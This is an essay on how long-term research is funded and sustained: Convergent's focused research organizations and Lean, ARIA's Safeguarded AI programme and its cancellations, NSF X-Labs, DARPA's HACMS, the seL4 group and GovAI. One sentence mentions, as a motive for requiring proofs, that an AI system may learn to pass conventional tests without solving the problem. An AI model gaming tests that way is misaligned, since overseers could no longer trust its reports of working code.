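DARPA, the American defence research agency, writes numerical targets into its contracts. Convergent copied this practice in many of its FRO proposals, but it worked poorly. Marblestone and colleagues say that the right targets are hard to forecast years in advance, and that teams learn most from their own failures.

An FRO might sign a contract to build software that can verify neural networks of 10,000 units by the end of the second year. Suppose the team discovers after six months that its users have much smaller networks, but that none of them can write down what "safe" means for their system. The team can either spend another 18 months on a target that no longer matters or ask its funder for permission to miss it.

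Convergent now gives each FRO a stable long-term aim, which it calls a North Star, and revises the nearer goals several times a year. Intermediate milestones show whether an approach is working, and a team may change its approach if it is not. Quarterly tasks can be as small as rerunning a set of samples. Startups work in a similar way, but they can judge progress by revenue or customer numbers, which do not suit an organisation building a basic research tool.

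Letting a focused research organization (FRO) revise its milestones protects researchers from being held to a plan they no longer believe in. It also makes the FRO harder to judge from outside, because a failing team can keep moving its own targets. Convergent tries to prevent this by holding teams to the few milestones that matter most. Convergent then needs people who can tell a sensible change of plan from an excuse, which is probably easier when a team is building a microscope than when it is developing a theory of agency.

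### Lean

The FRO closest to AI safety works on Lean, a proof assistant. A user writes a mathematical statement and its proof in a precise language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Lean could check a proof that a drone never enters an unsafe region, for example, but not whether the proof's model of the wind is realistic.

Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research years before he and Sebastian Ullrich founded the Lean FRO within Convergent in 2023, so the FRO began with a working tool. Lean FRO (2023) announced a five-year mission to make Lean easier to use, better suited to large projects and better at finding proofs automatically, and to help it become self-sustaining. The first funders were Simons Foundation International, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Richard Merkin. Breitner, a team member, lists about 20 people on the team.

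Lean has since become important to AI. A long proof written by an AI system may contain a mistake that a human reader would miss, but Lean's kernel will reject a faulty step. Marblestone and colleagues report that Lean helped Google DeepMind's systems reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2025 the AI company Harmonic used Lean to reach gold-medal standard.

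The Lean FRO publishes its plans, so we can compare what it expected to finish by July 2026 with what it still had to do that September:

| Part of Lean | Plan for August 2025 to July 2026 | Plan for September 2026 to February 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Code formatter | Make it available in a popular editor | Release it and keep refining it |
| Standard library | Publish a release candidate for version 1.0 | Move the basic parts close to their final form |
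| A faster way for compiled programs to store data | Include it in the new compiler | Work on the design, and start building in early 2027 |
| New notation for writing programs and proving them correct | Release it | Complete it |

Under a DARPA-style contract, several of these delays might have counted as missed milestones. But the Lean FRO had also taken on three AI projects that were not in its earlier plan. In one, Tau Ceti, mathematicians choose the results they want, AI agents write the proofs, and AI reviewers judge each contribution before it is added. The team has also put off building a debugger that users keep asking for, because AI agents are already good at finding bugs. In September 2026 it switched from yearly to six-month plans because its field was changing too quickly.

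The latest plan includes work that matters directly to safety. An error in the kernel could let a false proof through, so the team wants every user to be able to recheck proofs easily with independently written kernels. It is also building tools that would help outside teams verify real software.

The FRO's funding has grown. In July 2025 Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, gave $5 million to the Lean FRO and another $5 million to Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written in Lean. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib Receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko* describes the FRO's share as support for connecting formal proofs more closely with ordinary mathematical language. At $350,000 per person per year, $5 million would support 20 people for between eight and nine months. A software team needs no laboratory and may cost much less, but even at half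 that rate the gift would last less than a year and a half.

The five-year mission runs until 2028, and users will still need someone to maintain Lean after that. The Lean FRO has said it wants to become a foundation like those behind the programming language Rust and the operating system Linux, which companies that depend on the software help to fund. Harmonic, whose AI model relies on Lean to check its answers, has made a first donation. *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO* calls the gift the beginning of a partnership. But at the same cost per person, it would pay for one person for about ten months, and since Lean is free, each company can hope that others will pay.

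Companies that do pay may also influence what the foundation works on. The Lean FRO says customers have told it that tools for AI agents should come with Lean, and it now treats those tools as strategically important. Safety researchers may well benefit from them. But if an AI company and a small group verifying a medical device want different things, the company will probably have more say.

### The British competition

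In 2025 Convergent Research and ARIA, the British research agency, invited proposals for FROs in areas ARIA had chosen, including mathematics for safe AI. Convergent's *Call for Focused Research Organizations (FROs) in the UK* suggested a budget of £10 million to £14 million over three to five years. Applicants could ask for more if they had a credible plan to raise the rest. At the top of that range, 20 people working for five years would cost £140,000 per person per year, roughly half the cost in the American example after conversion to dollars.

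Nearly 100 teams applied for a six-month training programme, and five won places. The programme took about 20 hours a week and offered each participant £20,000, so founders could keep their existing jobs while they planned. If they won funding, they had to lead the new organisation full-time.

ARIA's *Innovator Circles, FROs, and a look into biological computation* lists the five teams' subjects. One team wanted to study brain connections in disease, one to make environmental data easier to use, one to breed algae that could help corals survive heat, and one to monitor and forecast the state of ecosystems. The fifth was working on hardware-enabled governance of AI, building equipment that can verify how people use AI chips.

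The hardware project seems well suited to an FRO because it had a definite product to build, which both governments and AI companies could use. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple recommend either an FRO or a DARPA-style programme for this kind of work, because the equipment could verify compliance with AI chip rules without intrusive surveillance.

ARIA gave its two awards to other teams. Its *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026) announced £14 million for Meridial, which is building a microscope system to track connections between brain cells in living animals, and £7 million for Echo Labs, which will measure and forecast the condition of ecosystems. The hardware team may still find another funder, but a good safety project can fit the model and still lose to good projects in neuroscience and ecology.

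Convergent Research (2026) calls both awards "initial". Echo Labs received less than the lowest budget suggested in the call, so even a £10 million plan would leave it £3 million short. The process was also fairly slow. About 15 months passed between Convergent's webinar for applicants in January 2025 and the launch of the two FROs in April 2026, long enough for a researcher to finish one of the UK AI Security Institute's shorter grants.

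### Which safety work fits

Marblestone advises founders to say exactly what they will build, why it will be far better than what exists, and how large numbers of people will come to use it. He warns them against proposing to investigate a question or to make progress in a general area.

Much of formal verification passes this test. An FRO could build a program that checks neural networks, or a power grid controller that comes with a proof of safety. Engineers could try either one and see whether it worked. A large public dataset of failures in AI systems would also have obvious users, though newer systems might fail in different ways before a five-year project finished. Convergent is looking into FROs for controlling AI systems.

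After an FRO finishes a tool, someone still has to adopt it. Hardware that verifies how people use AI chips is of little value if chipmakers won't install it, and a power company may refuse a new controller that its engineers don't understand. Each of Convergent's FROs recruits a committee of experts to help with adoption. A safety FRO would need to involve its users early, preferably before it had spent most of its money.

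Agent foundations does not fit the focused research organization (FRO) model. Its researchers cannot say what they will have built in five years, and outsiders would struggle to judge the work at a go/no-go point in the second year. An FRO's usual lifespan is also a problem, because the Howard Hughes investigators took four or five years to pull ahead of their peers, and many FROs would be winding down by then. A theory group also has little use for most of the engineers and equipment that make an FRO expensive.

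Rodriques is more flexible than this suggests. He says an organisation's form should follow from its mission, that seven years is fine if the work needs it, and that some independent laboratories are more exploratory than FROs. A donor could keep the useful parts of the model, such as secure money, independent hiring and full-time staff, without requiring a product. Eight mathematicians costing $200,000 a year each could work for ten years on $16 million, which is less than Convergent's smallest usual budget. That money may be harder to raise than money for an FRO, because an FRO can tell donors what their money will buy and when the spending will stop.

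Even when the work fits, an FRO will usually cover only one stage of a ten-year programme. In verification, it suits the stage after someone has found a promising method and before engineers use it widely. Lean followed roughly this course, starting at Microsoft Research and then moving to an FRO, with a foundation planned for later.

### America's X-Labs

In 2025 the White House recommended long-term agreements with focused research organizations, and that December the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced Tech Labs, a plan to support independent research organizations. By May 2026 NSF had renamed the plan X-Labs and promised it up to $1.5 billion over ten years.

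NSF's original terms, since updated, require an X-Lab to control its own hiring, pay, spending and research direction without asking a parent institution, and to be able to make decisions within days. Its board, if it has one, must be separate from its parent's. The Future of Humanity Institute would not have met these terms at Oxford. Convergent has seats on the boards of some FROs, so they might also have to change, depending on how strictly NSF applies the rule on boards.

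X-Labs give teams less financial security than a fully funded FRO. A team first receives up to $1.5 million for a preparatory phase of 9 to 12 months. If NSF selects it again, it can receive up to $50 million a year for two to three years, and then it faces another decision. The ten-year figure applies to the whole initiative, and no team is promised funding for that long. If every team received the maximum for three years, $1.5 billion would pay for only ten teams, with nothing left to continue their work. In 2025, Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, had proposed steadier support for 25 laboratories, with seven years of funding each, according to AIP, which publishes science policy news.

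NSF also pays for a milestone only after the team has completed it and NSF has accepted the evidence, so a new organisation needs other money to pay its staff in the meantime. Teams may ask to renegotiate their milestones, which avoids the worst of the problem Convergent had with fixed targets, but NSF has to agree.

NSF had named five topics by September 2026, none specifically about AI safety. The first two were scientific instruments and quantum systems, and the three added later include "Super Intelligence for Physical Systems". NSF wants teams to produce technology that private investors will be ready to develop further. Rodriques had hoped for more support for open-source work and public goods, which the private sector neglects. A free proof checker might have trouble attracting investors, even if many companies used it. In September 2026, NSF asked for suggestions for further topics,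 which gave safety researchers a chance to propose one.

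## How well does the programme-manager model protect research?

An X-Lab proposes its own programme and asks the government to pay for it. An older American model starts with a programme director, who finds teams to do the work and decides which to keep. DARPA, founded in 1958, developed this model, and ARIA copied it. DARPA calls the director a programme manager.

### How DARPA runs a programme

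A DARPA manager usually comes from a university or a company and stays for three to five years. The manager describes something that nobody can yet build, persuades the agency's leaders that it is worth trying, and invites outside teams to compete for contracts, since DARPA has no laboratories of its own. The contracts run in phases. After each phase the manager can keep a team, change its task, or drop it and give the money to a rival. Most programmes last only a few years, about as long as a manager stays at the agency.

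Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, identify the model's two main elements as an agency free of many administrative rules and directors with real authority to design programmes, choose projects and manage them actively. They think the model suits research with a practical mission, on a technology at the start of its S-curve, in a field where the existing system of funders and companies works badly. A technology's performance usually follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all. Near the start, a little well-aimed money can show that rapid improvement is possible. Once companies can see this, they have reason to invest, and the agency's money can probably do more elsewhere.

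Formal verification fits this description fairly well, because it has practical uses and few companies have been willing to pay for it. Agent foundations is no better suited to a programme director than to a focused research organization.

A programme director can back a strange idea that a review panel would reject. This matters for risky research, which seems to do badly when panels decide on renewals. But the research then depends on that director's continued support. If each director stays for four years, a ten-year programme will need at least three, and agencies generally hire new directors to start new programmes.

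### What the ARIA Act protects

Ministers introduced the bill to create ARIA in March 2021. Their department said that ambitious research requires patience and that it wanted to give the agency "the necessary long-term security". Times Higher Education's *Ministers give ‘high-risk’ science funder 10 years to prove worth* (2021) reported that ARIA would also be able to start and stop projects according to their success. Ministers therefore never meant the agency's security to extend to its projects.

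Two sections of the UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* provide this protection. Section 3 allows ARIA to give particular weight to research that could bring large benefits but carries a high risk of failure. In its explanatory notes to the Act, the government predicts that ARIA will fully achieve only a small fraction of its goals and accepts that some programmes may not succeed for years. Section 8 prevents ministers from dissolving ARIA until February 2032, ten years after the Act passed.

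Tolerance of failure protects an agency better than it protects the people it funds. Suppose ARIA runs 15 programmes and each has one chance in five of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.8^{15} \approx 96\%.$$

ARIA will almost certainly have a success to show Parliament, even though each team has an 80% chance of failing. Section 3 allows ARIA to fund a team with those odds but does not require ARIA to keep funding it.

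The Act leaves several ways to stop ARIA's work:

| Who decides | What they can do | Limit in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Minister | Dissolve ARIA | Not before February 2032, and then only after consulting ARIA and winning a vote in each House of Parliament |
| Minister | Cut or withhold ARIA's grant | None |
| Minister | Order ARIA to stop an activity | The minister must think it necessary or expedient for national security |
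| Minister | Remove the chair and most other non-executive board members | The minister must consider the grounds appropriate |
| ARIA | Cancel or redirect a programme | None |

A later Parliament could also repeal the Act, but the grant is the more obvious weakness. Under section 4, the minister "may" make grants to ARIA but is not required to, and the conditions can include repayment. The minister cannot dissolve the agency but could still withhold all its funding.

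In November 2024, Lord Drayson, a member of the House of Lords science committee, asked how ARIA would secure its future when the government would decide on its next budget the following spring, years before its formal review, according to a press report reposted by SoylentNews. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, said he wanted to settle in advance what share of its programmes should succeed, so that nobody would take one programme's failure as evidence that the agency had failed.

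In June 2025 the government promised ARIA at least £1 billion over the four years to 2030. The agency had not yet spent all of its original £800 million, according to Times Higher Education's *Former Darpa official named new Aria chief executive*. But the new funding will run out about two years before the ban on dissolving ARIA expires.

ARIA has also outlasted two of the departments responsible for its grant. The business department held that role when the Act passed. The science department, DSIT, later took over, according to ITPro's *What is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)?*. By October 2026 the government had abolished DSIT too, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). ARIA did not have to argue for its existence again each time, as a team inside either department might have,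 because it is a separate legal body with its own property.

In the United States, the Trump administration has tried to eliminate or dramatically shrink ARPA-E, the Energy Department's version of DARPA. The country's leading scientific advisers strongly endorsed the agency in August (Hiar, 2026, *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*). ARIA would be in a similar position if a British government opposed it, since ministers could cut its grant without dissolving it.

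### The original plan for Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Its budget is £59 million, within the usual range of £50 million to £80 million for an ARIA programme. Its first director was David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, who had spent years working out how mathematics could make AI systems trustworthy.

Under his plan, a powerful AI system would design controllers for important systems, such as power grids, rather than control them directly. People would first write a mathematical model of the system and a specification of how much risk they would accept. The AI would then produce a controller and a proof certificate, which is evidence that the controller meets the specification. A small, trusted program would check the certificate, and only a controller that passed would go into use. ARIA called this arrangement a gatekeeper.

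The function that keeps a drone out of its unsafe states is one such certificate. In a power grid, where demand and equipment failures are partly random, a proof can usually only limit the chance of harm. One way is to find a function $V$ that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not rise on average from one moment to the next:

$$E[V(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t] \le V(x_t).$$

The chance that the system ever becomes unsafe is then at most $V(x_0)$, where $x_0$ is its starting state. If $V(x_0)$ is 0.001, the risk is no more than one in a thousand. Finding a suitable $V$ for a large system can be extremely hard, but checking one is much easier. The AI can therefore do the search without anyone having to trust it, though people still have to trust the model of the grid.

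ARIA divided the work into three technical areas. The first would build the tools, including mathematical languages for models and specifications, software to store and check proofs, and ways for people to review them. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects in this area. In the second, ARIA would give £18 million, about 30% of the programme's budget, to a single nonprofit to develop the machine learning. The third would apply the results to problems such as balancing energy networks and running clinical trials.

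Dalrymple also had a political aim. If gatekeepers produced large economic benefits, governments and companies might agree to deploy powerful AI only through them.

### Cancelling the machine-learning phase

ARIA ran the £18 million competition in two phases. In the first, it paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months developing full proposals. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalls telling two colleagues, shortly before applications for the second phase closed, that ARIA would more likely than not choose nobody. It had not occurred to him that they could abandon the competition so late until the agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and on a later call so did Ilan Gur, then chief executive.

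ARIA published this account on 28 November 2025, about 17 months after the programme began. The agency had cancelled an £18 million award after a conversation and a call.

Dalrymple's reason was that commercial AI had improved faster than he expected. Over the previous year, each of four or five leading models had been more capable than he had predicted for that date. Measurements by METR, which tests how long a task AI systems can complete, had also exceeded expectations. Many of the skills that the nonprofit was supposed to develop would probably soon be available in commercial models.

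ARIA then reviewed the rest of the programme and cancelled the second phase of applications as well. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan had relied on the possibility that companies would not make the most dangerous AI openly available, so that a gatekeeper could offer a safe way to use it. ARIA now considered that assumption false and decided to concentrate on cybersecurity, where it thought the need for dependable tools was greatest and most urgent.

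Dalrymple moved from director to technical adviser in 2026, which ARIA says was his own choice. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, succeeded him as director. She already knew the teams and the mathematics, so the programme avoided the gap that often follows a founder's departure.

*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised thesis for the programme from May 2026, gives a further reason for the changes. International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. AI agents can now write software much faster than people can check it, and Ammann wants the agents to produce proofs along with the code.

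The thesis also renumbered the work, so "Technical Area 2" now means applications, although in earlier documents it means the cancelled machine learning:

| Work | Number in the original plan | What happened | Number since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tooling | 1 | Existing contracts continued, and the area gained £18 million | 1 |
| Machine learning | 2 | ARIA cancelled the £18 million award | None |
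| Applications | 3 | First-phase projects continued, but ARIA cancelled the second phase and turned to cybersecurity | 2 |

### What the programme does now

Dalrymple designed the tools for controlling physical systems such as power grids, but ARIA now wants them to cover software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents too. Ammann compares this ambition to the relational model, the theory published in 1970 that underlies most modern databases.

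Many AI agents would work in parallel on their own copies of a large model, and the database could require a proof before accepting a change. An AI system may learn to pass conventional tests without solving the problem, but this is much harder when it has to supply a proof. The remaining danger is that people have specified the wrong thing, so part of the tooling money goes to helping them find hidden assumptions and awkward cases.

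Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent messages over dedicated wires, but many of these connections now use the internet, where attackers can reach them. DARPA's HACMS programme had already shown that verified software could resist attack, and AI might make such proofs much easier to produce.

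ARIA invited cybersecurity proposals until 1 July 2026, seeking teams to build verified components and one team to attack them. It has since opened a rolling competition for builders. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that winners will work in eight-week sprints while an outside partner tests each finished system. ARIA reviews applications quarterly, may fund none of them, and may pause the call or close it early.

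Eight weeks is a reasonable interval for feedback on software. A lot depends on whether ARIA responds to a disappointing sprint by offering advice or ending the contract. Either way, this competition offers little to a team that needs two years to develop a new kind of proof.

By September 2026 ARIA had also moved the programme from a research area called "Mathematics for Safe AI" to one called "Trust Everything, Everywhere".

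### Who kept their funding

The existing tooling teams were well protected. ARIA told them that their contracts, funding and objectives would not change, and by May 2026 it had committed all the money for tooling. Their area had also gained £18 million. That would employ about 64 people for two years at £140,000 per person per year, the figure from ARIA's call for focused research organizations. It may be difficult to find that many people who understand the mathematics before the programme ends.

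A contract protects a team only until it expires. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* showed that at least seven of the 22 theory projects had closed, without distinguishing those that had finished from any that had stopped early. One of the closed projects was Vanessa Kosoy's work on learning-theoretic AI safety, probably the closest in the programme to agent foundations. The programme lasts about three and a half years, so even if ARIA funded a ten-year project for that whole time, the project would need other money for most of the decade.

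The teams working on applications did less well. They could finish their first-phase projects, and ARIA said it might extend the contracts of a few that had made exceptional progress, but the competition they had been preparing for no longer existed. One team, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of it. The team has industrial partners, so it may be able to continue without ARIA. An academic group with a promising model of a power grid would probably have a harder time.

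Applicants for the £18 million had the least protection. ARIA had not promised any of them the award, and the first-phase teams had received some money. Even so, applicants had planned organisations, approached possible staff and perhaps turned down other work before ARIA withdrew the competition just ahead of the deadline. Nobody lost a job at the winning organisation because it never opened, but it would have been a nonprofit with its own staff and governance, and it might have continued after 2027.

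### Good judgement or reallocation?

ARIA's decision on machine learning can be judged by comparing what the £18 million would have achieved in each use. Suppose the machine-learning work would be worth three times as much as more tooling if commercial models fell short, and nothing if they did not. Let $q$ be the chance that commercial models develop the necessary skills anyway. Moving the money to tooling is then the better choice if

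$$3(1-q) < 1, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

Dalrymple seems to have thought that $q$ was well above two-thirds. Later evidence supports him, at least on software. Ammann cites a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a task the testers estimated would take a human engineer two to 17 weeks. Copying the behaviour of an existing program is a different skill from proving a new one safe, but a small nonprofit would have struggled to keep pace with models improving so fast.

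The decision also follows from the model, because ARIA is supposed to pay for things that are unlikely to happen without it, and AI companies were already spending heavily on better reasoning. If ARIA had kept to its plan, it might have spent 30% of the programme's budget on something researchers could soon buy from several suppliers. Cancelling before the award also did much less damage than closing a new organisation a year later would have. The money stayed in the same field, where it could support work that companies were less likely to fund.

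This would appeal less to a researcher who wants to spend ten years on one problem. Within two years of starting, the programme had dropped one of its three parts and redirected another, partly because timelines had shortened and it needed to have an effect sooner. Dalrymple favoured information technology partly because its feedback loops are faster. A programme manager could make the same argument against any slow project whenever AI progressed faster than expected, even if the project was going well.

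Poor political prospects are also a weak reason to drop technical work. International agreement on gatekeepers may have become unlikely in 2026, but a serious accident could make governments want them a few years later. They would then need working examples in power grids and hospitals, which take more than a few months to produce. One of the main purposes of long-term funding is to continue such work while it is out of favour.

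The new plan also makes the programme more dependent on AI companies. Ammann lists how much AI agents can help as an open question, since it will depend on how well aligned and reliable they are. Proof checking reduces the need to trust the agents, but it cannot stop a company from raising its prices or withdrawing a model. Dalrymple also hopes that companies will use the open-source tools to train their next models to reason better. This would make the tools more useful, but some safety researchers would object to public money helping speed up AI development.

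Cancelling the machine-learning award looks like good judgement. Dalrymple had designed the plan himself, the evidence against it had built up over a year, and the teams had not yet started the main work. The case for cancelling the second phase of applications is weaker. A safety case for a power grid is just as useful when commercial models are good, and those models might make one easier to produce. Ammann intends to return to physical systems as the tools mature and is considering another competition in 2027, but the programme is due to end that year.

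The two cancellations also differ in who made the decision. A programme counts as cut short unless the people doing the work decide to end or redirect it. By that rule, the application teams' work was cut short, because ARIA cancelled it when it was already under way, but the machine learning plan was not, because Dalrymple redirected it himself.

None of these changes came close to the limits in the 2022 Act. Section 8 protects the agency for ten years, not its programmes, so it would not have applied even if ARIA had closed all of Safeguarded AI. A researcher at ARIA is protected by their current contract and by the director's belief in the work.

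### ARIA's awards to American firms

The freedom that let ARIA cancel a competition in days also lets it fund recipients that a more cautious funder would avoid. In 2026 a joint investigation with the Guardian found that ARIA had given £52 million, or 13% of the £400 million it had allocated in two years, to 12 companies with American roots. Nine were based in the United States, and the other three had American headquarters but had set up British branches shortly before winning their awards.

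Amin and Wichers describe several of ARIA's awards in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*. The venture capital firm Pillar VC received £10.9 million to run fellowships for AI researchers, a day after it registered a British subsidiary. ARIA also awarded almost £9 million to Rain Neuromorphics, a chip company backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, to develop AI that uses less energy. Rain was later reported to be seeking emergency finance, and ARIA has closed one of its two contracts with the company.

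Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, said it was unclear how funding American technology and venture capital firms met ARIA's duty to benefit the UK. ARIA replied that over 80% of its money goes to teams based in Britain. It said it funds foreign organisations to bring their abilities to the country and writes protections into their contracts. Normal Computing, which received £6 million, said that ARIA had required it to build a British operation and that it had since invested about one and a half times the award in the UK.

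The duty is looser than Onwurah's criticism suggests. ARIA must "have regard to the desirability" of benefiting the UK, and the Act expressly allows it to support work abroad. The awards may therefore be lawful but still poor choices. Outsiders have trouble judging them because ARIA publishes the names of those it funds but is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, except for requests about the environment. Ministers wanted the exemption partly to save staff time, but it also makes it harder for ARIA to show that a controversial award was sensible, and ministers may remember the controversy when they next set its budget.

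Restricting awards to British institutions would address some of the criticism, but it would have excluded several of Safeguarded AI's theory projects. Their leaders include mathematicians at universities in Tallinn and Pisa, and two independent researchers.

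## Can a programme last ten years by moving from one institution to another?

Safeguarded AI will run for about three and a half years, but it builds on software research that an Australian group began in the 2000s. That research has since moved through an American defence programme, a science agency, a university and several companies. Lean also moved, from Microsoft Research to a focused research organization. A long programme may therefore not need a long-lived institution, provided its people and results move to a new one before the old one closes.

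### From a helicopter to ARIA

High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) was a DARPA programme to build vehicle software that attackers could not take over. Security Affairs' *DARPA HACMS program for a software without pervasive vulnerability* described it as a four-year programme costing about $60 million. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* dates it from August 2012 to April 2017.

A red team of professional hackers first attacked ordinary vehicles, and by February 2013 they had taken control of every research vehicle in the programme. Other researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the 100,000 lines of code on a hobbyist's quadcopter. They also divided its main computer into partitions, so that an attacker who broke into one could no longer reach the others. The partitions relied on seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which memory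 and devices. seL4's Australian developers had proved mathematically that it follows its specification.

The researchers next moved to Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, Boeing's engineers thought it was secure, but the red team quickly reached the flight-control computer. After the researchers modified the software, the red team tried for six weeks and failed. DARPA then gave the red team control of the partition that ran the camera, and they could not get out of it. They failed again when the helicopter was in the air with two test pilots on board.

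DARPA is describing its own success here, but in August 2021 it invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to attack the quadcopter. Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* reports that none succeeded.

Kathleen Fisher, who created HACMS, became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026, nearly nine years after the programme ended. Safeguarded AI had started in 2024 and announced its turn towards cybersecurity in November 2025, so she did not bring the idea to ARIA by moving there. DARPA's *Dr Kathleen Fisher* dates her first period at the agency from 2011 to 2014, so other managers ran HACMS for more than two years after she left. She then chaired the computer science department at Tufts University, and returned to DARPA in 2021.

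The expertise survived because several organisations had it at once. The Australian group released seL4 as free, open-source software in July 2014, so anyone could keep using it after HACMS ended. DARPA paid for a follow-on project, CASE. John Launchbury, who managed HACMS after Fisher, is the founder and chief scientist of Galois, a company that had worked on the programme. In 2020 he joined the first board of the seL4 Foundation, which brings together organisations that use and develop the software, according to CSIRO's *seL4 developers create open source foundation*.

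### How the seL4 group nearly closed

The seL4 software fared much better than Trustworthy Systems, the group that built it. The group began at NICTA, a research organisation that the Australian government set up around 2003. The government later stopped funding NICTA and merged it into Data61, part of the national science agency, CSIRO. *A Story of Betrayal* (2022), by the group's leader, Gernot Heiser, is an angry account of what followed.

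Heiser knew that HACMS and several other projects would end at about the same time, and that new grants would take about a year to arrive. The group had saved money to cover the gap. CSIRO took this money after the merger and then cut the group because of the gap. Many of the staff were on fixed-term contracts, so managers could shrink the group by letting contracts expire. The core seL4 team lost more than a quarter of its members in a year, and one important project finished very late. The new grants arrived in 2017, as Heiser had expected.

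Heiser considered moving the group to the University of New South Wales (UNSW), where he was a professor. CSIRO persuaded him to stay with better terms, and in return he promised to offer it any grant it could accept. In 2019 the US Air Force offered to support the group's research on timing leaks, in which one program learns another's secrets from how long operations take. UNSW was already running this project, but Heiser kept his promise and sent the money to CSIRO. CSIRO accepted a second year's payment in late 2020, but returned it a few weeks later and refused to pass the grant to UNSW, so the project lost the money.

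Trustworthy Systems says it shrank from over 50 people to fewer than 20 in the two years before July 2021. CSIRO announced in May 2021 that it would close the group as part of a new strategy centred on AI. A spokesperson quoted in iTnews' *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS* called formal methods a "mature area of technology" that others now supported well.

CSIRO was partly right. The foundation already existed, and three of the group's verification leaders had just set up a company, Proofcraft, which has since taken over most of the group's proof development and maintenance. But companies that use seL4 have less reason to pay for research on unsolved problems such as timing leaks. That research showed little sign of decline. Heiser's *Dishonest and Contradictory* (2021) counts three best-paper awards for four papers in the previous two years.

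Less than two weeks after CSIRO confirmed the closure, UNSW offered the group six months of funding. In *TS in 2022* (2022), Heiser says that most of his staff had job offers within days of the announcement and that many accepted. Money was easier to replace than staff, because new grants came sooner than the six to twelve months he had expected, and within ten months he had raised more than in any previous year. Many good students joined, but they could not immediately replace the experienced operating-system engineers who had left.

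UNSW rescued Trustworthy Systems, while Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped the Future of Humanity Institute from hiring. The two groups seem to have fared differently mainly because of how their hosts treated them. Heiser's head of school found the bridging money himself, and UNSW lets Heiser control the grants he brings in. The group's *TS News* shows that it was still working there in 2026.

### The governance team that left Oxford

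The Governance of AI Program began at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017 and became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) a year later. It studies how governments and companies should manage AI. GovAI became independent of Oxford in June 2021, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*.

GovAI's immediate reason for leaving Oxford was that its director, Allan Dafoe, was offered a senior post at DeepMind. Oxford would not let him hold both positions, and GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on his own. Sandberg's explanation is that the team left to escape the philosophy faculty's restrictions. Both explanations are plausible. GovAI's leaders had already considered setting up a nonprofit, partly because it would mean much less administration.

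GovAI kept much of what it had when it left its institute. Most of its members already worked for other universities, companies and think tanks, so they did not need new jobs. Ben Garfinkel, who took over as acting director, had belonged to the group and its predecessors for five years. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, temporarily acted as fiscal sponsor, and philanthropic funders supported the new organisation. GovAI also stayed in the same building as the institute.

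Dafoe remained involved as GovAI's president while leading a team at DeepMind. GovAI kept his knowledge of the work, but its president was employed by one of the AI companies whose regulation it studies. GovAI wrote conflict-of-interest rules to deal with this.

By July 2022 GovAI had received about $3.8 million from three funders, roughly four-fifths of it from Open Philanthropy. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records spending of $11.9 million in 2025, almost double the year before. GovAI ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff, about as many as the whole Future of Humanity Institute had at its peak. If the team had stayed at Oxford, it would have faced the hiring freeze and then the institute's closure in 2024.

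The separation took longer than these dates suggest. GovAI calls 2025 its "first full year as an independent organization", more than three years after it left the university. A team planning a similar move will probably have to rely on another organization's accountants and legal status for a while.

GovAI shows that an organisation can survive a move, but it is weaker evidence that a ten-year programme can. Its recent projects include studies of the cost of data centres in the United Arab Emirates, the effects of AI on jobs, and the risk of biological attacks. It warns that its researchers' priorities may change substantially within a year. An organisation with many short projects can finish some before a move and start others afterwards, whereas a team halfway through a ten-year proof has to take the unfinished work with it.

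### Agent foundations after MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) housed agent foundations research for eleven years. When it stopped in 2024, the team left without a fiscal sponsor like GovAI's, and its members had to look for funding individually. Scott Garrabrant has since moved to Resolution, so at least part of the work is again based at a shared institution.

ARIA has funded Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which uses the mathematics of how machines learn to study the behaviour of AI agents, for a shorter time. The project has since closed, so its funding from Safeguarded AI can't have lasted much more than two years. A theory project like this can move cheaply because it doesn't need equipment such as a helicopter. But it also produces nothing that an aircraft company would pay to maintain while the researchers look for their next grant.

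An engineer who has never met Heiser can download seL4 and check its proofs by computer, so the work can continue even after most of the original team has gone. Agent foundations has published results too, but its unwritten knowledge of failed ideas is lost when the researchers leave. A written agenda helps if it states the open problems and explains why earlier attempts at them did not work. Without one, the programme can still end even if a new employer hires a few of the researchers.

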